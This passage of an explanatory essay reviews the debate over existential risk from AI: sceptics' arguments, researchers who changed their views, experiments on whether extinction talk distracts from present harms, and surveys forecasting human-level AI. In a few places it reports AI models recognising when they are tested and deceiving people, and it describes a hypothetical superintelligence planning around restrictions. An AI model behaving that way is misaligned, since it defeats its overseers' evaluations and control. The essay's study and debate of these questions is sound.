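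The sceptics could fairly ask for evidence, but they had little of their own. Rodney Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts did no better than anyone else. Brooks took this to show that "no one knows, they just guess", which would also apply to predictions that human-level AI was centuries away.

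Even experts' short-range forecasts could fail badly. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that could caption a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the program was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw, but he granted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong.

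Many of Brooks's own claims can now be checked.

| Brooks's claim in 2014 or 2015 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning does not help a machine grasp that cats resemble dogs more than salamanders | Wrong |
| It does not help a machine explain its answers or reason about what would follow if they were false | Mostly wrong, though the explanations can be unreliable |
| Nobody is really trying to give robots broad knowledge of the world | True then, but several companies now do it |
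| An image-labelling program cannot tell where in the picture the baby is | Wrong of current systems |
| Dexterous hands will take very hard work | Right so far |
| With great luck, AI will have a lizard's intentionality by 2044 | Probably too pessimistic, but it depends on what counts as intentionality |
| Evil AI is no concern for a few hundred years | Too early to test, but several of his reasons no longer hold |

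Brooks's claim about cats was doubtful even when he made it. In early 2015 Hinton and two colleagues at Google pointed out that a network's mistakes show which things it treats as similar. For example, it is far more likely to mistake a BMW for a rubbish lorry than for a carrot. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented a system that controlled a robot arm using a model trained on text and images from the web, which is roughly what Brooks had said nobody was trying.

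He was more accurate when he admitted uncertainty. In his 2015 essay he wrote that researchers were trying to add "focus of attention" to deep learning, and that nobody knew how hard this would be or whether it would work. Two years later, Google researchers published a network design built almost entirely on attention, and nearly every major language model since has used some version of it. These models also supplied what Bengio had said was missing, since they learn mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. They pass his paragraph test easily. They also translate well even though they still need far more text than a person does, which undermines Ng's argument.

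Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has held up better than his predicted dates. His 2014 views were badly wrong about programming and mathematics but roughly right about housework. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* recorded that the best model read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, and that AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the new AI100 panel listed embodied AI (AI that works through a physical body) among the great open challenges.

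### The claim that nothing useful can be done yet

Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison has some merit, because safety research on a machine that nobody knows how to build may apply to the wrong kind of machine. Some of MIRI's early mathematics, for example, turned out not to fit deep learning.

But whether it is too early to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on how far away the danger is. If human-level AI is 50 years away and making it safe takes 40, people have ten years to spare. If the work takes 60, they are already late. Overpopulation on Mars would also develop slowly and visibly, whereas Bostrom feared that a superintelligence might arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell instead compared the situation to moving the human race to Mars without considering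 what people would breathe when they got there.

Researchers could also do useful work on the software Ng was already shipping. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. One network learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions became the reward for another, which learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons. Chatbot makers later adopted the method. It has not solved the control problem, but it appeared only two years after Ng said he did not know how to work on that problem productively.

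Like the sceptics, some people who thought the problem hopeless saw no point in starting work on it. At the Royal Society, an audience member told Bostrom that people could not even control computer worms, so containing an advanced AI would be impossible. Bostrom replied that people seemed to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself. Both views, he said, conveniently implied that there was nothing to do now.

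### The claim that the fear harms the field

LeCun worried that hype would bring on another AI winter. The 2016 AI100 panel was more concerned that fear and suspicion among governments and voters would lead to missteps that slowed AI down or drove it underground, which would also hold up work on making it safe. In March 2017, Ng said that talk of evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of people losing their jobs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

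Most of this did not happen, and even if all of it had, that would not show that the danger was unreal. There was no AI winter, and Smith lists investment "unprecedented in scale and speed" among the 2026 panel's findings. The panel's prediction about safety work was also wrong in the short run, because Musk's fear led him to fund FLI's first round of research grants. Ng was right to worry about jobs, but so was Gates, who had mentioned both jobs and superintelligence in the same short answer.

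LeCun had a point about credibility. Musk had forecast serious danger within five to ten years. People stop listening when such forecasts fail, so researchers who cared about the risk had good reason to wish he had not made his.

### Who changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Language models had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, partly because thousands of copies can instantly share what each has learned. His opinion about whether people could control smarter machines hardly changed.

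Bengio's views changed more. In May 2023 he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take only a few years or decades. By 2026 he was also citing experimental results. "We can't be in total denial about those risks", he said in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI newsletter Transformer about a 220-page safety report to which 100 experts had contributed. The report warned, among other things, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests harder to trust. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading laboratories.

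LeCun has not changed his mind. While he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he called existential fears "preposterous" and compared the people who held them to an apocalyptic cult, TIME's *Yann LeCun* reported. He had seen the same progress as Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio had taken reassurance mostly from the belief that advanced AI was far off, so faster progress changed their minds. LeCun's main argument is that an intelligent machine need not want power, and faster progress does little to refute that. Ng's argument did depend on advanced AI being far off, yet he still said in 2023 that he could not see how AI would cause human extinction.

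Brooks has not changed his mind either, though he has published a yearly scorecard of his own predictions since 2018. In September 2018 he discussed AI on the EconTalk podcast, in an episode called *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*. The host, Russ Roberts, began by asking him to explain Amara's law, which Brooks had quoted in a 2017 article. It holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. One listener said it was strange to hear this from someone who dismissed long-term dangers by listing what machines could not do yet. Another, Robert Wiblin, objected to Brooks's claim that none of the people worried about AI had ever worked in it, and replied with a list that included Russell, Legg and the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

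## Critics who thought the debate itself did harm

Ng and LeCun worried that talk of superintelligence would harm AI research. Other critics thought the debate drew attention away from people outside the field, such as the translators whose work AI systems learned from and the defendants whom software wrongly labelled as dangerous.

### Lanier and the translators

In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge.org. Lanier had been reading about Musk's and Hawking's fears, and he talked for an hour. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) and invited replies. Eighteen people took part, including Brooks, Pinker and Russell. Lanier had argued that the whole conversation started from a confusion, whereas the comments that MIRI answered were about whether a superintelligence would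 be dangerous.

Lanier liked AI techniques and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. But he disliked the story that AI programs are steps towards a new form of life that will surpass people. In his view, those who looked forward to this and those who dreaded it believed the same myth, which worked like a religion, with an end of days and an all-powerful being.

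Lanier's main example was machine translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that matching phrases in a new document against an enormous collection of human translations worked much better. News and slang change daily, so companies keep gathering new examples from millions of translators, without telling them or paying them for it. Lanier said that translators' pay and prospects were declining severely. The translation services could not run without translators, which makes these workers different from the makers of buggy whips, to whom they are often compared and whom the car put out of business.

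Lanier thought the myth helped hide this. If a company presents its service as a clever being with a name, customers have little reason to ask who did the work. He compared the translators to labourers who hear that they are building a pyramid for a god, when they are really building it for the priests.

Later events have supported this part of the essay. The chatbots of 2026 learned from text by millions of people, few of whom had agreed to it, and writers, artists and newspapers have sued AI companies as a result. But a reader can accept this argument and still agree with Bostrom, because paying the translators would not make a superintelligence safer.

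Lanier also argued more directly that the fear was misplaced. He imagined that anyone could print a cheap drone that could fly off and kill somebody. It would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system had sent it. Society would have to control the drones either way, and he thought that people in technology preferred fantasies about AI to that uncomfortable political problem. He was right about drones, but his argument holds only if the danger comes through some device that governments can restrict. Bostrom's superintelligence could also work through money, computer networks and people, and could plan its way around a restriction.

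### Systems already in use

In a June 2016 article in the New York Times, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research wrote that the people speaking loudest about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might well be a machine that outranked them. She argued that AI already threatened people who faced discrimination.

That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, the law professor on the AI100 panel, made a fuller case in Nature. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) pointed out that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI systems, though there were no agreed methods for measuring the lasting effects on the people concerned. Crawford and Calo also criticised the many researchers who rejected the idea of a singularity but still supported putting relatively untested systems into important institutions.

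One of their examples came from a 2015 study of a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further treatment, and the program learned to classify them as low risk. This resembles the failures that Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described, since the program did well on the measure its makers had given it while doing badly at what they cared about.

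In another example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

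Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it catches 80% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, so even a program that produces a single number can raise the question of whose values it should follow.

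Crawford and Calo thought the usual responses were useful but insufficient. Companies often acted only after a scandal, as when Google changed its image software because it had labelled a black couple as gorillas. Designers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed that the system would go ahead. Thought experiments about robot takeovers, or about driverless cars choosing whom to hit, left out questions such as whether a city should spend money on buses instead. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone involved, from the first idea onwards. In Chicago, for example, where police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, a researcher might ask whether they used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

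The article makes a strong case that these harms were real and that too few people were studying them. It gives much less support to its opening claim, that fear of future AI was distracting researchers. The authors observed that takeover scenarios had dominated public debate, but newspapers can cover a subject heavily without drawing researchers away from other work. Crawford's point about affluent white men is a good reason to suspect that the group had overlooked something, but it gives little reason to think the group was wrong about superintelligence.

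### A flattering belief

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford like Bostrom, found the fear funny until Gates, Hawking and Musk took it up. In his 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, written for a philosophy newsletter, he called it "irresponsibly distracting" and a "rich-world preoccupation" that ignored famine, poverty and environmental disasters.

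Floridi described two churches and thought both were mistaken. Singularitarians believe that a superintelligence is coming and that this generation must save humanity from it. "AItheists" believe that computers cannot think, so there is nothing to discuss. He counted the philosopher John Searle among the AItheists. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) had grouped Searle with Lanier among that autumn's critics. Floridi's own view was that machines were no cleverer than a toaster but were changing society anyway, partly because people kept rearranging the world to suit them, as carmakers do when they build a factory around their robots. He thought the serious danger was that people would misuse such machines.

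He accepted that a superintelligence would be dangerous if it appeared, but said the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. His charge that the debate was a distraction therefore depends on his confidence that a superintelligence was about as unlikely as the horsemen. If it is more likely, "rich-world preoccupation" is a strange description, since extinction would kill the poor as well.

Some of the evidence behind Floridi's confidence is now out of date. His Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016) described a contest in which a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The winning program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi concluded that existing technology was no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon.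 Language models, which grew out of the neural networks of that period, now answer the judge's question easily. In May, *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), in the magazine Aeon, cited a different failure, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours. Floridi's practical advice, that everyone should share the benefits and society should bear the costs when AI disrupts jobs, holds up better than his forecast.

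Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the belief that AI is an existential danger in a humorous talk at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. Much of *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* was about what the belief does to people. He called it a religion for atheists, who get to build God instead of worshipping one, and counted four ways it offered them immortality. He added that it was urgent and needed money, like other religions.

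Cegłowski thought the astronomical numbers of future lives gave believers an excuse to ignore present problems, because if trillions of lives depend on AI, it is irrational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He recalled hearing a similar argument under communism, when people had to put up with shortages because the authorities were busy fixing the world. California had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and he saw his own rich industry doing nothing about it. He also accused technology leaders of scheming and accumulating power like the superintelligence they feared, and named Altman as his favourite example.

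The criticism that belief in existential risk from AI stops people from caring about problems such as malaria fits some people better than others. It does not fit Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders behind Open Philanthropy, who gave more to global health charities than to AI safety in those years.

In January, MIRI published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which compared him to someone betting against the Wright brothers because so many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly. It argued that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell medicine does so only by looking at the details. MIRI also rejected his joke that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. It replied that people are much easier to persuade than cats, and that a program with an internet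 connection could hire somebody to do it.

MIRI was right that a belief can resemble a religion and still be true. But Cegłowski didn't want to rely on the details, because he considered himself easily persuaded and distrusted long chains of argument that nobody could test. He said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of the time. That was already an exaggeration, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed experiments four months earlier. By 2026, researchers were routinely testing whether models deceive people or notice that they are being evaluated.

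Maciej Cegłowski began and ended his talk with the physicists at Los Alamos, who checked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. At the end he imagined them thinking only about the atmosphere and forgetting that they were building a weapon. The real physicists thought about both, and only a few of them had to do the calculation. In 2016 the institutes were asking for little more than a similar arrangement, with a few people studying the risk from AI while others worked on its more immediate problems.

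### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, feared that alarm about AI would slow its progress. Every year it gave a Luddite Award for what it considered the worst attempt to hold back technology. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees in December and asked the public to vote. In January, ITIF (2016) reported that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27% of the vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said Musk and Hawking were not Luddites themselves but had frightened policymakers and the public, which was likely to reduce support for research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the awards dumb and objected that not all innovation is good.

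Crawford and ITIF both disliked the talk of an apocalypse, but they would have agreed on little else. ITIF's other nominees for the award included states that restricted automatic licence plate readers, whereas Crawford and Calo wanted more scrutiny of police technology. Investment in AI kept growing, contrary to ITIF's forecast. Atkinson found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk, whose alarm had led him to help launch OpenAI a month before the award.

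### Whether the fear distracts people

MIRI argued that attention to one danger from AI would probably draw attention to others, and repeated its case for starting early. Others tried to bring the two sides together. The research priorities that accompanied FLI's January 2015 letter covered unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars as well as the control of superintelligence. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. The pneumonia program suggests that they were at least partly right, since finding out what a system has actually learned can help both sides.

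Someone who agrees with all this may still have to choose what to work on. The amounts of money involved, at least, were small in this period. FLI's first grants came to about $7 million, while the US government alone spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Musk, who paid for the grants, probably would not otherwise have spent the money on addressing bias in sentencing software.

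A more plausible harm is that the debate drew attention away from other problems. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark and Bostrom had written wonderful stories, which made their scenarios easy to talk about but did not make those scenarios the greatest risk. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such stories make people worry less about other harms from AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

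Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the average ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

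| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, uncertain |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

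If existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be likely to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop in May narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not reappear in June. The February result gives MIRI some support, since reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of ordinary harm too. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

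*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. The participants read a few headlines once, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. An editor with one front page or a parliament with limited time may have to drop one subject to take up another. Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers, and the experiments did not survey researchers, funders or legislators. Two of the three experiments also asked about a petition or support for AI policies, but the article's main results do not include those answers.

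Grant records would be better evidence. Attention to existential risk jumped after the May 2023 statement on extinction. If funders who then moved into AI safety cut their grants for work on discrimination or labour, while similar funders who stayed out did not, that would be good evidence of distraction. If the safety money came from new donors, the claim would look much weaker. Records of draft laws could show whether lawmakers dropped protections against biased software as they added clauses on catastrophic risk. It would also help to make a simple change to the Zurich experiments and give each participant a fixed budget to divide between the risks.

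Talk of existential risk may not even attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction. This makes talk of extinction less likely to be a distraction, but also less likely to win public support.

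### The critique in 2025 and 2026

Critics still repeat the old objections, although several of the facts behind them no longer hold. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk, including the line about experiments. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats the comparison with religion and suggests that readers can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. Like Crawford, Grba objects that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy countries.

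Grba puts much more weight on the interests of AI companies than the critics of 2016 did. By 2025 the leading companies were themselves warning about extinction, and Grba argues that they used the warnings to seek rules under which only large, established firms could build the most advanced systems. This argument would have been hard to make in 2016, when Schmidt and Zuckerberg were telling people not to worry and ITIF was complaining that the warnings hurt the industry. A licence that only a few companies can obtain would benefit them whether or not the danger was real, so their interest in it is a reason to examine the rule's details but is very weak evidence about the risk.

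## When human-level AI would arrive: surveys and forecasts

Between 2014 and 2017, experts disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive. Shane Legg of DeepMind expected it in the mid-2020s, while Brooks saw nothing to worry about for a few hundred years. Four surveys asked larger groups of researchers, and in all four the typical answer was more than 25 years. That is much closer to the view of Bostrom, who denied that a breakthrough was near, than to Musk's. But slight changes in wording shifted the answers by decades, so the dates are less reliable than the number of respondents might suggest.

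### The survey in Bostrom's book

Bostrom wanted numbers for *Superintelligence*, so he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported that 170 of the 549 people contacted, or 31%, replied. Müller and Bostrom thought the phrase "human-level" would put some people off, so they asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

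Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean year for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because some people chose very distant dates from a menu that ran to the year 5000. Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never", which seven people gave for the 50% chance and 28 gave for the 90% chance. Counting those 28 answers as very late dates would push the 90% median beyond 2075.

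The table shows medians except in the last column, which gives the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, described as an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
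| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

People at the two conferences on general intelligence sent 42% of the replies, so they strongly influenced the overall figures. They believed that the field should return to its old goal of building machines with general abilities, and unsurprisingly they expected success sooner. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or later. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited authors are the best guide to what established AI researchers thought, but only 29 of them replied.

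People who found the subject silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of the three expected HLMI earlier than their group did, which is mildly reassuring, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

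Respondents also picked the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, and could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 40% and large datasets with 36%. The first questionnaires went out in November 2012, weeks after the Toronto group's ImageNet result. Neural networks trained on large datasets have since produced most of the progress, so many of these experts were forecasting when HLMI would arrive without having guessed how people would build it.

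### What the 18% meant

The most widely repeated figure from Müller and Bostrom's survey was the 18% for existential catastrophe. They had asked each person to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 18% was the average assigned to the worst one. *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a 2015 post by DaveS7 on the technology site Slashdot, quotes an Epoch Times article that misreported this average as a share of respondents, saying "a full 18 percent believe" a superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe.

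The Epoch Times treated an average probability of catastrophe, 18%, as the share of researchers who expected one. The average would be 18% if 18 of 100 researchers were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out, but also if all 100 gave it an 18% chance and none expected it. The newspaper made the same mistake about good outcomes when it wrote that a slight majority had said advanced AI would be a net positive. Respondents gave good outcomes an average probability of 52% and bad ones 31%. They were also asked about HLMI, not superintelligence, and were told to assume that HLMI would exist.

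The 8% average among the most-cited authors needs even more care because it comes from only 29 replies. Two people who were certain of catastrophe and a third who gave it a 32% chance could produce that average even if the other 26 all answered zero.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Etzioni thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honoured for their work, and 80 of them answered. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose "never", and 7.5% expected it within 25 years.

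Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had cited that answer as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that the medians in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that most experts also expect the worst effects of climate change to be decades away, and that nobody treats this as a reason to ignore them. They added that Bostrom had asked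 the 100 most-cited researchers about outcomes, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad result.

In his reply of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that scientists should judge claims about risk by data and that his article had offered some. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend his inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat", which Dafoe and Russell had mainly attacked.

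That step fails for the reason they gave. Etzioni's data do support the narrower claim that few eminent AI researchers expected superintelligence soon. His survey was better on that question than Bostrom's because it had 80 replies from eminent researchers, while Bostrom's had 29.

Dafoe and Russell also overstated what the surveys showed. They joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but someone who gave it a 60% chance of ever arriving would also have ticked "more than 25 years". Their 15% figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, and "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. They called the two surveys entirely consistent, which is true of the dates, but a quarter of Etzioni's fellows said "never", compared with 4% of Bostrom's respondents on the 50% question. Some of that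 difference must come from the wording, since superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, but it still suggests that outright disbelief was more common among senior researchers than Bostrom's survey had indicated.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

While Etzioni was collecting answers, Katja Grace was preparing a much larger survey. She led AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers, 352 (21%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

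FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the survey, so it was not independent of the institutes. But the invitation did not mention the subject, which made it harder for people to take part because they had strong views on it. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found that the non-respondents had more citations and had been in the field longer, an average of 11 years compared with 9. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so these differences probably did not distort the forecast dates much.

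Grace and colleagues used a far more demanding definition of HLMI than Bostrom's. It required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

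Another group of respondents answered questions about the full automation of labour, meaning the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave a 10% chance of this within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the researchers put it 77 years later. The two groups were random samples of the same people, so chance or a difference in expertise cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

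The gap has persisted in later surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a gap of about 70 years in 2023 and wrote that they did not know the reason. They noted that people who answered the question about full automation had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then had to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. This may well explain most of the gap. It is easy to agree that machines will eventually do "every task" because the phrase is abstract, but someone who has just pictured a surgeon has a specific obstacle in mind.

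Researchers' forecasts changed with the wording of the question, even when the event was the same. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, quotes an example from Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey. Researchers gave a median of 40 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, but a median probability of 30% when asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because nobody knows which produces better forecasts.

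Forecasts varied almost as much by where researchers had studied. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Many of the Asian graduates were working in the West by then, so differences in the research they knew about are unlikely to explain the gap.

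Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into one date requires choosing which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. For example, if three people give HLMI by 2050 a chance of 90%, 30% and 0%, the mean is 40% but the median is 30%.

Most respondents probably had no settled forecast until they were asked for one, and the wording of the question then strongly affected their answers, so neither 45 years nor 122 was "the experts' date". Still, under either definition, the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at everything within 20 years. For anyone who accepted MIRI's view that the safety work would take decades, that was enough reason to start.

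The computer scientist Toby Walsh ran the last of the four surveys in 2017, asking a broader group that included roboticists a question almost identical to the one about HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace and colleagues put the comparable figure from their survey at 2057. This is good evidence that machine learning researchers' forecasts were not unusual, but it doesn't show whether the question was a good one, because Walsh used nearly the same wording.

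### What researchers expected to follow

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of it, and a 20% chance of an explosive increase in technological progress in the same period. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors had given a median 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. Most researchers therefore did not expect the sudden jump that the most alarming scenarios depended on, though few ruled it out.

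The median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". The figure for the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey was 8%, but they were not necessarily more worried, because the 8% is a mean and the 5% is a median. A few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without moving the median. In the 2023 survey, for instance, the median was again 5% but the mean was 9%.

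Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers did not show how many others agreed with them. The 2016 survey partly answered that question by asking respondents about an excerpt from Russell's argument that a system may set variables that its objective leaves out to extreme values. About 70% said that the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, although only 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. Most respondents (63%) also thought that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, in line with Ng's view that it was too early to work on it.

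### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers had also estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones narrower than HLMI, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, so some of their forecasts could be checked before the middle of the century. Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked them in early 2023. He judged that the forecasts implied AI would have reached about nine milestones by then and that it had reached ten, though he said the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15 because some descriptions were vague.

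He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A perfect score is zero, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. On average they had the pace about right, since they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.26 if they had expected each to take two thirds of the time.

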